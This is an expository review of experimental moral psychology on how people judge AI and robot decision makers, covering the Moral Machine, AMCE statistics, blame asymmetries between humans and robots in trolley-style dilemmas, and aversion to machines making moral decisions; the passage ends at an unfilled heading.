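# How reliable is experimental moral psychology about AI decision makers?

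## What do these experiments ask, and what would make them reliable?

Experimental moral psychology studies moral judgment by giving people a situation, changing one or more details at random, and recording how their judgments change. Since the mid-2010s, psychologists have used this method to study judgments about machines. They ask the public what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid killing someone, whether a computer should decide who gets parole, and how much blame a robot deserves for a death. Nearly all the situations are invented, and most of the answers come from online questionnaires. Developers now use some of these answers to test and tune AI systems, and the same answers appear in debates about law, so their reliability matters outside psychology.

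The best-known example is the Moral Machine, an online game that opened in June 2016. In one of its dilemmas, a self-driving car's brakes fail. If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against a "do not cross" signal. If it swerves, it kills its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The visitor sees a picture of each outcome and clicks on one. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported what people chose in this and millions of similar cases. The question was always "What should the self-driving car do?", and visitors could not decline to answer or choose to treat both groups alike.

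One click on this dilemma reveals very little about the visitor's motives. A visitor who saves the passengers may be thinking of the boy or the red signal, may feel that a car has a duty to its passengers, or may simply prefer that the car not swerve. Researchers need many dilemmas whose details vary independently to separate these motives.

### Three ways of asking

A common alternative to the Moral Machine's design keeps the story fixed and changes the decision maker. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz recruited 633 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay, and had them read about a coal mine. In one version, a repairman checking the rail system notices four miners on a train that has lost its brakes and steering. If the train continues, it will hit a wall and kill all four. If he switches it to a side rail, it will slow down and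 the four will live, but it will kill a miner working there in a headset. Other participants read the same story with an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" or an AI in the repairman's place. Each participant then learned whether the agent had switched the train, judged whether the agent's decision was morally wrong, and used a slider to rate how much blame the agent deserved.

This is a vignette experiment, in which people read and judge a short invented scenario, with some detail varied at random between readers. Readers are randomly assigned to the version with the man or the one with the robot, so the two groups should be alike on average in age, politics and temperament. If their verdicts differ by more than chance would explain, the change of agent caused the difference, though it is harder to establish which feature of the agent mattered.

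In another design, participants judge who should make the decisions, without reading about an accident. Bigman and Gray, in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, told participants that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions. Half then read that a human driver would make these decisions in a new car model, and the other half read that an autonomous computer program would. Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether this was appropriate, whether the driver or program should decide, and whether it should be forbidden. Later studies in the paper covered decisions in parole, medicine and war.

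In the third design, used in the Moral Machine, people choose between accident outcomes, and the machine's authority to decide is assumed. The three designs can produce answers that look contradictory even when each person's views are consistent. For example, someone may believe that no car should ever weigh one life against another and still click on the picture in which the child survives, because the game offers only two pictures.

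Four claims from this research have spread most widely. The first is a human–machine asymmetry, meaning that people judge the same act differently when a machine does it than when a human does. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reported that people expected robots, more than humans, to sacrifice one person for the good of many, and blamed robots more when they did not. Second, Bigman and Gray claim that people are averse to machines making moral decisions, in that they find such decisions less acceptable from a machine than from an adult human. Third, according to Bigman and Gray's summary, a 2016 study by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found that people want a self-driving car to save the greatest number unless they are the driver, in which case they want it to save them. This is usually described as a gap between the cars people endorse and the cars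 they would buy. The fourth is the Moral Machine's ranking of whom to spare, which puts humans before pets, larger groups before smaller ones and the young before the old.

### What the Moral Machine measured

The Moral Machine game collected 39.61 million decisions in ten languages from about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories, all of whom chose to visit the site. Awad and colleagues built it at this scale to vary nine factors at once. An ordinary survey can test whether people would rather save many lives than few, but combining nine such questions produces millions of different scenarios, far too many for an ordinary survey to cover.

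A session consists of 13 dilemmas. Twelve of them focus on six attributes of the potential victims, with two dilemmas per attribute: species, number, age, gender, physical fitness and social status. The thirteenth is entirely random. In each of the twelve, the software also randomises three features: which group survives if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car or both are on the road, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Each group has one to five members, drawn from 20 characters that include a baby in a stroller, a homeless person, a doctor, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Awad and colleagues count about 26 million possible dilemmas, excluding the entirely random ones.

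The software matches the characters on the two sides of a dilemma. In an age dilemma, it pairs each person with an older version of the same person, such as a boy with a man or a woman with an elderly woman. In a gender dilemma, a female athlete faces a male athlete. In a number dilemma, one side has the same characters as the other plus some extra ones. The matching keeps differences in age separate from differences in gender. It also means that "sparing the young" includes choices in which the younger party was a grown man.

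Respondents showed a preference on all nine attributes. From the largest effect to the smallest, they favoured humans over pets, more lives over fewer, younger people over older people, people crossing legally over jaywalkers, higher-status people over lower-status people (executives over homeless people), fit people over large people, women over men, pedestrians over passengers, and staying on course over swerving. The first three effects were much larger than the rest. Effect sizes varied between countries, though some varied little.

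Awad and colleagues also used the entirely random dilemmas to estimate each character's chance of being spared when it appeared alone, compared with an ordinary adult's. A girl's chance was 0.15 higher and a cat's was 0.16 lower. The criminal's chance fell between the dog's and the cat's.

### How to compute an AMCE, and how not to read it

The ranking rests on a statistic called the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. It comes from conjoint analysis, a survey technique in which people choose between options that differ in several respects at once. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto introduced the statistic to political science in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014), with voters and immigration as their examples. For the Moral Machine, it is the average change in the probability of being spared when one attribute changes and the others vary at random:

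$$\text{AMCE} = \sum_{x} \big( E[Y \mid T = t_1, X = x] - E[Y \mid T = t_0, X = x] \big)\, p(x)$$

*Y* is 1 if a group is spared and 0 if it dies, so its average *E* is the share of such groups that are spared. *T* is the attribute of interest, here age, with the values *t₁* (young) and *t₀* (old). *X* stands for the other features of the dilemma, and *p(x)* for how often each combination of them occurs. The formula compares young with old among dilemmas that are otherwise alike, then averages the differences. When the software assigns every attribute independently of the rest, the formula reduces to the share spared among the young minus the share spared among the old, as *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) also explains.

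A hypothetical experiment could present twenty choices between saving a young group and saving an old one. In ten, the young survive if the car stays on course, and in the other ten they survive only if it swerves.

| Group | The group survives if the car | Times shown | Times spared | Share spared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | stays on course | 10 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Young | swerves | 10 | 7 | 0.7 |
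| Old | stays on course | 10 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Old | swerves | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |

Among groups that survive when the car stays on course, the young do better by 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Among groups that survive when it swerves, they do better by 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. Both situations occur equally often, so the AMCE of being young is 0.5. The same table gives an AMCE of 0.1 for staying on course, since the difference is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 for the young and 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 for the old. These values are not far from the real figures that Awad and colleagues report, which are 0.49 for age and 0.06 for staying on course.

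The 0.49 is the difference between the shares of choices that spared the younger and older groups, not the share of people who would spare the young. In the age dilemmas, a younger group always faced an older one and exactly one of them survived, so the two shares add up to 1 and must be 0.745 and 0.255. Visitors therefore spared the younger group in about three choices out of four.

That is a share of choices, which can differ from the share of people who favor the young. The young would be spared in three choices out of four, and the AMCE would be the same, if three quarters of visitors always spared the young and the rest always spared the old, if half always spared the young and the other half ignored age, or if every visitor spared the young three times in four. A carmaker or a legislator would want to know which of these is true, because the public is divided in the first case and more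 or less agrees in the last.

An AMCE can favour one group even when most people prefer the other. Suppose that two-thirds of visitors spare men in 55 percent of gender dilemmas, while the remaining third always spare women. Women then survive in 63 percent of the choices, and the AMCE in their favour is 0.27. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, showed that this can happen even when every respondent chooses rationally. The AMCE combines the direction of people's preferences with their strength, so a minority with strong preferences can outweigh a majority with weak ones. This makes sense for forecasting vote shares, since strong preferences do move more votes, but it is a problem for reading the Moral Machine as a referendum.

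An AMCE near zero also doesn't prove indifference. If half the visitors always spared women and half always spared men, the AMCE for gender would be exactly zero even though every visitor cared about it. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) describes an immigration survey in which country of origin seemed to matter little on average, although highly ethnocentric respondents favoured some countries over others.

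Some recent conjoint studies guard against these readings. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 14,239 people on AI regulation, emphasizes marginal means, which show how often people choose an option that has a given feature. For age in the Moral Machine, the marginal mean would be the 0.745 above. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) reports both statistics and warns against reading either as a majority preference.

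Each AMCE, and therefore the ranking, depends on which dilemmas the software generates. Late in the project, Awad and colleagues added a few dilemmas with the same kind of character on both sides, such as men against men, and kept them out of the main results. They expected that including such dilemmas at equal weight would halve the effects of species, age, gender, fitness and status, raise those of legality, being a pedestrian and staying on course, and leave the effect of number unchanged. In the published figures, the effect of age is about eight times that of staying on course. A different and equally defensible mix of dilemmas would have cut that ratio by more than half, even with the same people holding the same opinions.

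### Four questions inside one word

People who ask whether such findings are reliable may be asking whether the result replicates, whether the question measures the attitude it is supposed to measure, whether the answer holds for other people and other scenarios, or whether it holds over time. A study can do very well on one of these and badly on another.

Chance in who happened to answer, the most familiar worry about a result, has little effect on the Moral Machine's estimates. The age effect has a standard error of 0.0008, so sampling chance could hardly move it in the second decimal place. Awad and colleagues also checked whether estimates changed with a dilemma's place in the session or with the side of the screen on which a group appeared, and found only small differences. Their data and code are public, so other people can test the results for reproducibility, which is getting the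 same numbers from the same data, and robustness, which is getting similar numbers from other reasonable analyses. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) treats both as separate from replicability. All these checks concern a single set of answers to a single set of pictures.

To replicate a study, researchers must collect new answers from participants. In a direct replication, they run the same materials and method on new participants. In a conceptual replication, they test the same claim with different materials or measures. Scheutz and Malle did the second in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* by rewriting the coal mine story so that the train slows down because it hits the lone miner, which makes that death the means of saving the other four. Participants now judged the repairman and the robot alike. The asymmetry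 may be fragile, or it may occur only when the death is a side effect. Scheutz and Malle also point out that the new text spoke more of lives "saved", so the wording could be responsible. A failed direct replication leaves fewer alternative explanations, but a successful one doesn't show whether the result holds for other stories.

The two kinds are harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) gives the example of a 2009 American study that used President Obama as its example of a politician. It is unclear whether someone repeating the study today should use Obama or the current president. Studies of self-driving cars raise the same difficulty, because the cars seemed like science fiction to participants in 2015, but some participants in 2026 know them as taxis.

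That project's researchers tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018, the period that produced all four claims about machines. By the usual standard of a statistically significant result in the same direction, 49.3 percent of the papers replicated, while thirteen measures of success gave figures from 28.6 to 74.8 percent. The typical effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Some of that shrinkage was bound to happen because the team selected only positive results, and a failed replication does not prove the original wrong. Still, before looking at any direct evidence, a fair starting point is even odds that a finding of this type and age will replicate.

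Preregistration is one remedy for fragile results. Researchers put their hypotheses and analyses on public record before they collect data, so that they cannot try several analyses and report only the one that worked. Bigman and Gray preregistered their driving study, including a rule to exclude anyone who could not say afterwards who made the decisions in the car. They excluded 23 people under that rule. Preregistration has become common in the field. For example, Myers and Everett preregistered all four studies in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, which had 2,604 participants in total.

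Psychologists often measure how large an effect is, as distinct from whether it is real, with Cohen's d, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. In the driving study, the mean rating was 4.33 for the human driver and 2.80 for the computer program. The standard deviation was about 0.96, so d = 1.53 / 0.96, or about 1.6. If the ratings followed two bell curves of equal width, a random person from the human-driver group would give a higher rating than a random person from the program group 87 percent of the time. For a d of 0.5, conventionally a medium effect, the figure would be 64 percent.

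Smaller effects take more people to detect. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Bigman and Gray assumed a d of 0.5 and calculated that they needed 105 people per group for a power of 95 percent. The number of people needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so halving the effect quadruples the number. In the replication project, the typical correlation was 0.25 in the original studies, which corresponds to a d of about 0.5, and 0.10 in the repeats, which corresponds to a d of about 0.2. An experimenter who recruits 105 people per group expecting a d of 0.5 would need roughly 650 per group for the same power if the true d were 0.2.

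None of this helps without construct validity, the degree to which a question captures the attitude that researchers take it to capture. For example, the computer program averaged 2.80 on a scale with a midpoint of 3, so participants were on average close to neutral about a program that makes life and death decisions. The large d owes a good deal to how readily they accepted a human driver. This counts as aversion under Bigman and Gray's definition, which compares machines with humans, but a reader who knows only the paper's title would probably expect something stronger.

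The Moral Machine has a similar problem, because someone who saves the dog and lets the criminal die may just be showing which character they like better, not stating a rule for traffic. Visitors who chose to read a written description of the scene showed larger effects, which suggests that some of the others had misread the icons. In their review *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2023), three of the people behind the Moral Machine, note that results can also change depending on whether researchers ask participants what they would prefer as passengers, as other road users, or without knowing which of these they will be.

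External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other people, situations and times. Even a perfect measure of what website visitors think about cartoon accidents might lack it. In the game, there is no uncertainty about who is a child, who is elderly or who will die. Awad and colleagues call these assumptions technologically unrealistic and say they needed them to keep the project manageable. A real car would have to act on probabilities, and it is an open question whether people who save someone who is certainly a child would also save someone who is only probably a child. When experts disagree and a policymaker looks to the public to settle the matter, Bonnefon and colleagues say the public's consensus should first be shown to be robust across experimental designs and demographic groups, and free of prejudice.

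People's answers may change over time, either because public opinion drifts as driverless cars become familiar or because the same person answers differently from one week to the next. Psychologists call the consistency of one person's answers response stability, and they measure it by asking the same people the same question again. The Moral Machine drew from some 26 million dilemmas, so even a frequent visitor was extremely unlikely to see the same one twice. Its 40 million decisions therefore contain almost no evidence on whether people would make the same decision again.

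## Do people judge machines by different moral standards from humans?

For more than a decade, researchers have tested whether people judge machines and humans by different moral standards, often using the same coal mine story. The evidence now supports a narrower claim than the one made in 2015.

"Moral standards" can mean several things. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes judgments about norms, wrongness and blame. A norm judgment concerns a rule, for example whether a repairman may or should switch a train. A wrongness judgment concerns something the agent did on purpose. A blame judgment concerns the agent, and people making one consider the agent's reasons, its part in causing the harm and whether it could have prevented the harm. Someone can therefore hold a repairman and a robot to the same rule but blame the repairman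 less, perhaps out of sympathy.

### Ten years in the coal mine

The claim that people expect the sacrifice more from robots comes from a 2015 paper by Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, which reported two online experiments with 316 participants in all. Zhang and colleagues, who review this paper together with a 2016 study by Voiklis and colleagues, add that participants found the sacrifice more permissible for a robot, and that far fewer called it wrong when a robot made it. Participants blamed the human considerably more for making the sacrifice than for refraining, but blamed the robot almost as much for refraining as for making it.

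This pattern is a difference between two differences:

$$A = (B_{\text{human, acts}} - B_{\text{human, refrains}}) - (B_{\text{robot, acts}} - B_{\text{robot, refrains}})$$

*B* is the average blame in each version of the story. *A* is above zero when acting, compared with refraining, raises blame more for a human than for a robot. Zhang and colleagues describe the second bracket in the early results as close to zero, while Malle and Scheutz describe it as negative, meaning that the robot got more blame for refraining than for acting. *A* is positive on both accounts. A positive *A* doesn't mean that people blame robots more overall, although readers often interpret the asymmetry that way.

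The 2015 experiments were small, averaging 158 people each. If half of them read about each agent, an experiment of that size needs a true gap of about 20 percentage points in a yes-or-no answer to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Small studies that reach significance also tend to overstate the effect, because a modest estimate would not have been significant.

The same group soon found that it could make the asymmetry disappear. Earlier studies in Malle and Scheutz's laboratory had shown that the asymmetry can vanish when the text emphasizes the victims, so they varied the wording in their 2016 coal mine experiment. For half of the participants, they replaced "switch the train onto the side rail" with a phrase about directing the train toward the single miner. They also found the asymmetry only for a mechanical-looking robot, not for a humanoid one.

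Malle and Scheutz report that about 30 percent of the people in their original studies rejected the idea that a machine could be a moral agent. If those people set the blame slider to zero whatever the robot does, they lower its average blame and shrink the difference in blame between acting and refraining. A researcher could drop them from the analysis, but no one who read about the repairman would be dropped for the same reason, so the two groups might no longer be comparable.

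In a 2019 study by Malle, Magar and Scheutz, participants judged a decision about whether to launch a missile strike, made by a human, an autonomous drone or an AI controlling a drone. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) reports that participants found the same decision equally wrong whoever made it, but blamed machines more than humans for failing to act. In Japan, Komatsu and colleagues found that wrongness judgments depended neither on whether the agent was human nor on what it did, according to Zhang and colleagues.

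By 2025, Malle, Scheutz and five colleagues could draw on thirteen studies of trolley-style dilemmas, in which an agent can sacrifice one person to save several. Chen and Xie (2026), summarising the result in *The Alignment Target Problem*, write that people hold humans and robots to similar norms but blame humans less than robots for doing nothing. Drawing on this work, they attribute the difference to people feeling some empathy for a human who cannot bring himself to kill, but not for a robot.

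Of the two findings that made the 2015 paper well known, the difference in blame has held up, but the difference in expectations mostly has not. Thirteen studies are far better evidence than two, but they come from one research group that had a decade to learn which wordings produce the effect. They are therefore weaker evidence than thirteen studies by independent researchers would be.

### Other stories and other laboratories

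Zhang and colleagues gave 195 undergraduates a scenario in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless an agent switches it to a side track, where it will kill one. The agent was a railway worker or "an artificial intelligence program", and the students learned whether the agent had switched the trolley. On 100-point sliders, they rated the AI's conduct as less moral than the worker's (53 against 62) and blamed the AI more (44 against 32). The gap in blame is roughly 0.5 standard deviations. Their ratings of permissibility and wrongness did not differ reliably between the AI and the worker.

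As in the thirteen studies, the gap appeared in blame and not in the norm. But the students blamed the AI more whether or not it had switched the trolley, and *A* was not significantly different from zero. The published statistics imply an *A* of about 5 points, positive or negative, with a margin of error of about 15 points. With about 49 students per version, the experiment had a good chance of detecting *A* only if it was about 21 points or more, so it is weak evidence against the original pattern.

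In a second experiment, 194 students read about a footbridge, where the agent can stop the trolley only by pushing someone into its path. Students rated pushing 38 for morality, against 64 for leaving the person alone, and their ratings were almost the same whether the agent was a human or an AI. A third experiment, with the remaining 237 participants, included both dilemmas and produced similar results. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two dilemmas to emotion. They argue that a push provokes such a strong reaction that people hardly attend to who did it, whereas a switch leaves them calm enough to notice.

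That explanation is less convincing because another study of deaths used as a means does not agree with it. According to Chen and Xie, Chu and Liu reported in 2023 that more people thought a robot should make such a sacrifice than thought a human should. People may well judge machines differently depending on whether a death is a side effect or a means, but these studies do not settle which kind of death produces the larger gap between judgments of machines and humans.

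Stuart and Kneer used a story about pollution instead of a trolley problem. Jarvis manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting firm or a robot that "can make its own decisions", and either knows about the pollution or doesn't. Either a dry season leaves many local people seriously ill, or heavy rain dilutes the fertilizer and nobody suffers. Each of the 513 American participants read one of the twelve versions.

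What Jarvis knew had by far the largest effect on judgments of both wrongness and blame. The type of agent had no detectable effect on wrongness and a small effect on blame. When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the firm, the opposite of the pattern in the trolley studies. They even blamed the robot less when its fertilizer had harmed people than when it had not. Stuart and Kneer suspect that participants were unwilling to excuse the humans responsible, but I would need more evidence to accept that explanation.

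The drop was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it did not know (p = 0.078).

A further experiment with the same robot did not reproduce this result. Kneer and Stuart, in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, told 347 people that Jarvis the robot knew of a 20 percent risk of pollution and used the fertilizer anyway. Whether anyone fell ill had no significant effect on how much participants blamed the robot. One version of Jarvis had concepts such as "potato" and "dollar" but none of pollution or human health, and could not reason about what people think or feel. Participants blamed this version much less than one without these limits, and they judged the company's decision to use it more harshly. Giving the more capable version something like emotions made no further difference.

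This finding complicates every comparison between "a human" and "a robot". Readers know roughly what a repairman understands, but they have to guess what an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" understands. If two studies lead them to guess differently, the measured gap between judgments of humans and robots can change even if readers' moral standards don't.

According to a broader theory, people judge machines by results and humans by intentions. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022), by Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, cites more than 80 randomised experiments in support of it. The groundwater study fits this theory poorly, because the robot's knowledge mattered much more than the outcome. People may apply the human standard to a machine once they think it can plan and act, which would reconcile the two. Chen and Xie summarise Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo's own results this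 way.

Other studies put a human and a machine in the same story. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) ran three studies with 628 participants on driving, medicine and military decisions. In each story, the two agents acted independently and both contributed to a harm. Participants blamed an agent more if it had broken a norm, and this increase did not differ between humans and machines. In the third study, blame for one agent reduced blame for the other, regardless of which was the machine. People may treat the two agents more consistently when they see them side by side than when they read about only one.

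Experiments conflict even on a single type of accident. Stuart and Kneer describe two sets of driving experiments in which people blamed an AI driver more than a human driver for the same crash, while Kneer and Stuart cite another in which people blamed the AI less for hitting a pedestrian. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, a study in the United States, Japan and Germany, says the evidence on blame is mixed and depends strongly on context.

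Zhou (2025) reviewed 162 studies that compared people's interactions with an artificial agent to matched interactions with a human, and combined 468 effect sizes from 146 of them. On average, people attributed less responsibility to the artificial agent, so the pooled results don't support a general rule that people are harsher on machines. They make the coal mine findings look like a special case but don't refute them, because most participants in the pooled studies were interacting with an artificial agent or a person, not judging a stranger's decision about a train.

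### When people expect less arithmetic from a machine

The idea that people want machines to be utilitarian (to do whatever produces the best total outcome) comes largely from dilemmas in which the alternative is to do nothing. People respond differently to other dilemmas.

In 2025, Kneer and Viehoff introduced the term "value fork" for cases in which people think a human and an AI should act differently in the same situation. They found one in the allocation of scarce resources. As Chen and Xie describe the result, people were more likely to think that an AI should choose fairness over the greatest total welfare than that a human should. This is nearly the reverse of the 2015 finding. Kneer and Viehoff also observed that a fork is unlikely to appear in standard sacrificial dilemmas, because most people already favour the sacrifice for any agent.

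*Innocence over utilitarianism* removed the option of doing nothing. In eight experiments with 3,752 participants, a robot or a human had to rescue either one innocent victim of an accident or the two people who were to blame for it. Participants judged the robot more favourably when it saved the innocent person than when it saved the two people at fault, and a web survey of about 19,000 people showed the same pattern.

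### The robot, the repairman and the engineers

Chen and Xie tested the coal mine dilemma again with a larger sample and a preregistered analysis. In August 2025 they recruited 1,002 American adults through Prolific, an online panel, with quotas for sex, age and ethnicity. About 250 participants read each of four versions of the story. They did not learn what the agent decided. They answered yes or no to whether it was permissible to direct the train toward the single miner, and whether the agent should do so.

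The first two versions had the usual repairman and robot. In the third, the text added that the company's engineers had programmed the robot. The fourth kept this robot but asked participants to judge whether it was permissible for the engineers to program it to divert the train, and whether they should.

| Whom participants judged | Permissible | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
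| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, with its programming mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Of the 333 people who called the sacrifice impermissible, 89 said that the agent should make it anyway. Chen and Xie suggest that these people thought the sacrifice would bring about the best available outcome but still break the rule against killing. A paper that reports only whether people find the sacrifice permissible can therefore give a different impression from one that reports only whether they think the agent should make it.

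Chen and Xie conclude that there is no discernible difference between the repairman and the robot. That is accurate, but it is easy to misread as a finding that people treat the two equally. On "should", the robot scored 5.6 points higher, with a p-value of 0.143. A p-value of that size means that the estimate lies about 1.46 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is 5.6 / 1.46, or about 3.8 points. The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way:

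$$5.6 \pm 1.96 \times 3.8 \approx -2 \text{ to } 13$$

The data are compatible with no difference, with a slightly higher expectation of the human, and with a gap of 13 points in the direction that Malle and colleagues reported in 2015. If the true gap were 5.6 points, an experiment of this size would fail to detect it about 70% of the time. The figures for permissibility were identical, but the true difference could still be as large as about 8 points in either direction.

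To support a claim of equality, researchers must name in advance the smallest difference that would matter and then show that the data rule out anything larger. With a threshold of 5 points, they would need about 1,250 people per version for an 80 percent chance of success, even if the true difference were zero. That is five times as many as Chen and Xie had.

Mentioning engineers had a clearer effect. Participants' approval of the programmed robot was lower than their approval of the plain robot by 9.2 points on permissibility (p = 0.029) and 10.4 points on "should" (p = 0.008). When participants judged the engineers themselves, approval was lower than for the plain robot by 8.1 points (p = 0.053) and 13.4 points (p = 0.001). After a strict correction for four comparisons, only the two "should" results would remain statistically significant.

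The result also depends on which robot is compared with the repairman. On "should", the plain robot scored 5.6 points above the repairman, and the programmed robot scored 4.8 points below him. Neither gap is significant, but the difference between the two robots is. Their descriptions differed only in a reminder that somebody built the robot, which is true of every robot. Researchers who ask whether people expect more sacrifice from machines than from humans may get opposite answers depending on whether they include that reminder.

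Chen and Xie use these results to separate three possible targets for a machine designed to follow human values: how people think a human should act in the situation, how they think a machine should act, and how they think a designer should program the machine. The evidence for a difference is strongest between the machine and the designer. The engineers also scored below the repairman, by 8.2 points on permissibility (p = 0.050) and 7.8 on "should" (p = 0.058), but both results are borderline.

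Chen and Xie offer two explanations for the lower approval. Programming turns a single tragic choice into a standing rule, and people may accept the choice but not the rule. Or people may object to a machine making such a decision at all, however it decides. In an exploratory analysis, Chen and Xie had a language model sort participants' written reasons. Objections to a robot making the decision appeared in 7.6 percent of answers about the plain robot, 12.4 percent about the programmed one, and only 5.6 percent about the engineers, although approval of the engineers was just as low. The second explanation therefore seems incomplete. Chen and Xie also did not specify whether the engineers had written explicit rules or trained the robot on data, and people may hold designers less accountable for behaviour that a system learned.

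Their experiment has no bearing on the most durable part of the asymmetry, because they did not ask about blame.

### Which version of the claim recurs

| Study | Measure | Sample and story | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and colleagues, 2015 | Should, permissibility | 316 people, two experiments, coal mine | Sacrifice more expected and more acceptable from a robot |
| Malle and colleagues, 2015 | Blame | Same | More blame for a robot that does nothing |
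| Malle and Scheutz | Blame | 633 people in the first of three studies, coal mine | Asymmetry for a mechanical-looking robot only |
| Malle and colleagues, 2019 | Wrongness | Missile strike | No difference |
| Komatsu and colleagues | Wrongness | Japan, moral dilemma | No difference |
| Malle and colleagues, 2025 | Norms | 13 studies, trolley-style dilemmas | Similar for both |
| Malle and colleagues, 2025 | Blame | Same | Less blame for a human who does nothing |
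| Zhang and colleagues | Permissibility, wrongness | 195 students, trolley | No reliable difference |
| Zhang and colleagues | Blame | Same | More blame for the AI, whatever it does |
| Zhang and colleagues | All measures | 194 students, footbridge | The act matters, the agent does not |
| Stuart and Kneer | Blame | 513 people, polluted groundwater | Less blame for the robot when harm occurs |
| Meier and colleagues | Blame | 628 people; driving, medicine and war | No difference |
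| Kneer and Viehoff, 2025 | Should | Scarce resources | Fairness more expected from an AI |
| Chen and Xie | Permissibility | 1,002 people, coal mine | Same percentage for both |
| Chen and Xie | Should | Same | Robot 5.6 points higher, inconclusive |

The difference that recurs is in blame for inaction. People tend to blame a robot more than a human for letting several people die rather than sacrificing one to save them. In a trolley experiment from a different laboratory, Zhang and colleagues found that students also blamed an AI more than a human for inaction, but the students blamed it more for acting too. Outside such dilemmas, the difference often disappears or reverses.

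The evidence that people expect machines to be more utilitarian than humans is weaker. It comes from small early experiments. The larger coal mine study was inconclusive, and results from dilemmas about fairness and innocence suggest the opposite.

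## Do people object to machines making moral decisions?

Someone can hold a robot and a repairman to the same rule about switching a train and still think that nobody should have left the choice to a robot. Questions about blame and permissibility measure that objection poorly, because the story has already put the robot in charge of the switch. Bigman and Gray asked about the objection directly in 2018 and found large effects. In later experiments, people objected to machines making some decisions but not others, and for a few tasks they seemed to prefer the machine.

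### Nine studies in four domains

Bigman and Gray ran nine studies with Americans and Canadians recruited through Mechanical Turk, and collected close to 3,000 completed questionnaires. After the driving study, they ran one about parole. Half the participants read about CompNet, a supercomputer that government agencies use for calculations and decisions, and the other half read about a state committee of legal experts, mental health experts and community representatives.

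In the medical studies, a child named Jason has been hit by a car. Surgery could save him from paralysis but has a 5 percent chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either Dr. Jones or a computer system called HealthComp decides to operate. In the military studies, either a colonel or CompNet fires a missile at a suspected terrorist in a crowded suburb. Participants rated the decision maker from 1 to 5 on the same three items as in the driving study.

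| Study | Decision | People | Human | Machine | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Life-and-death driving decisions | 242 | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.60 |
| 2 | Parole | 241 | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| 3 | Surgery, the child dies | 240 | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| 4 | Missile strike, four children die | 242 | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.17 |
| 4, repeated | Same strike, different description | 243 | 2.77 | 1.65 | 1.03 |
| 5 | Missile strike, fails or succeeds | 485 | 3.53 | 1.90 | 1.50 |
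| 6 | Surgery, the child recovers | 239 | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.62 |
| 9 | Surgery, success rates given | 482 | 2.94 | 2.49 | 0.38 |

The values of d for Studies 4, 5 and 9 are calculated from the published means and standard deviations. The paper reports a d of 1.26 for Study 4, which doesn't match those figures. For Study 9 it reports a partial eta squared (a measure of the share of variance explained) of 0.34, but the test statistic implies 0.034. The error makes the weakest result in the paper look like one of the strongest.

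The gap between human and machine runs from 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations in medicine and from 1.0 to 1.6 elsewhere. It remained even when the decision turned out well. In Study 5 the gap did not shrink detectably when the missile killed the terrorist and caused only minor injuries to bystanders, and in Study 6 people still preferred the doctor after HealthComp's surgery had cured the child. An expectation that the machine would do worse therefore does not fully explain the gap. In all these stories, though, the machine decides to operate or fire, never to hold back.

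Studies 7 and 9 suggest that the objection is less firm. In Study 7, 100 people chose who should decide about Jason's surgery: 4 chose HealthComp, 32 chose Dr. Jones, and 64 chose Dr. Jones with HealthComp's advice. In one part of Study 9, 201 people chose between the doctor and the computer. When both had a success rate of 75 percent, 7 percent of participants chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 20 percentage points higher than the doctor's, 72 percent did, which is hard to reconcile with a firm moral prohibition. However, when other participants rated just one decision maker instead of comparing the two, a higher success rate made no detectable difference.

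Bigman and Gray acknowledge that they did not test whether the aversion is specific to morality. They did not compare moral decisions with non-moral ones, such as decisions about warehouse stock, so a general distrust of autonomous machines would produce the same results.

They repeated Study 4 themselves, removing the phrases that called CompNet "totally lacking in emotional compassion" and said the colonel had plenty of it. The effect was almost as large. The independent experiments described below all use other materials, so they are conceptual replications. They can show the limits of the aversion, but not whether another laboratory would get a d of 1.6 from the same questions.

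### Is a missing mind the reason?

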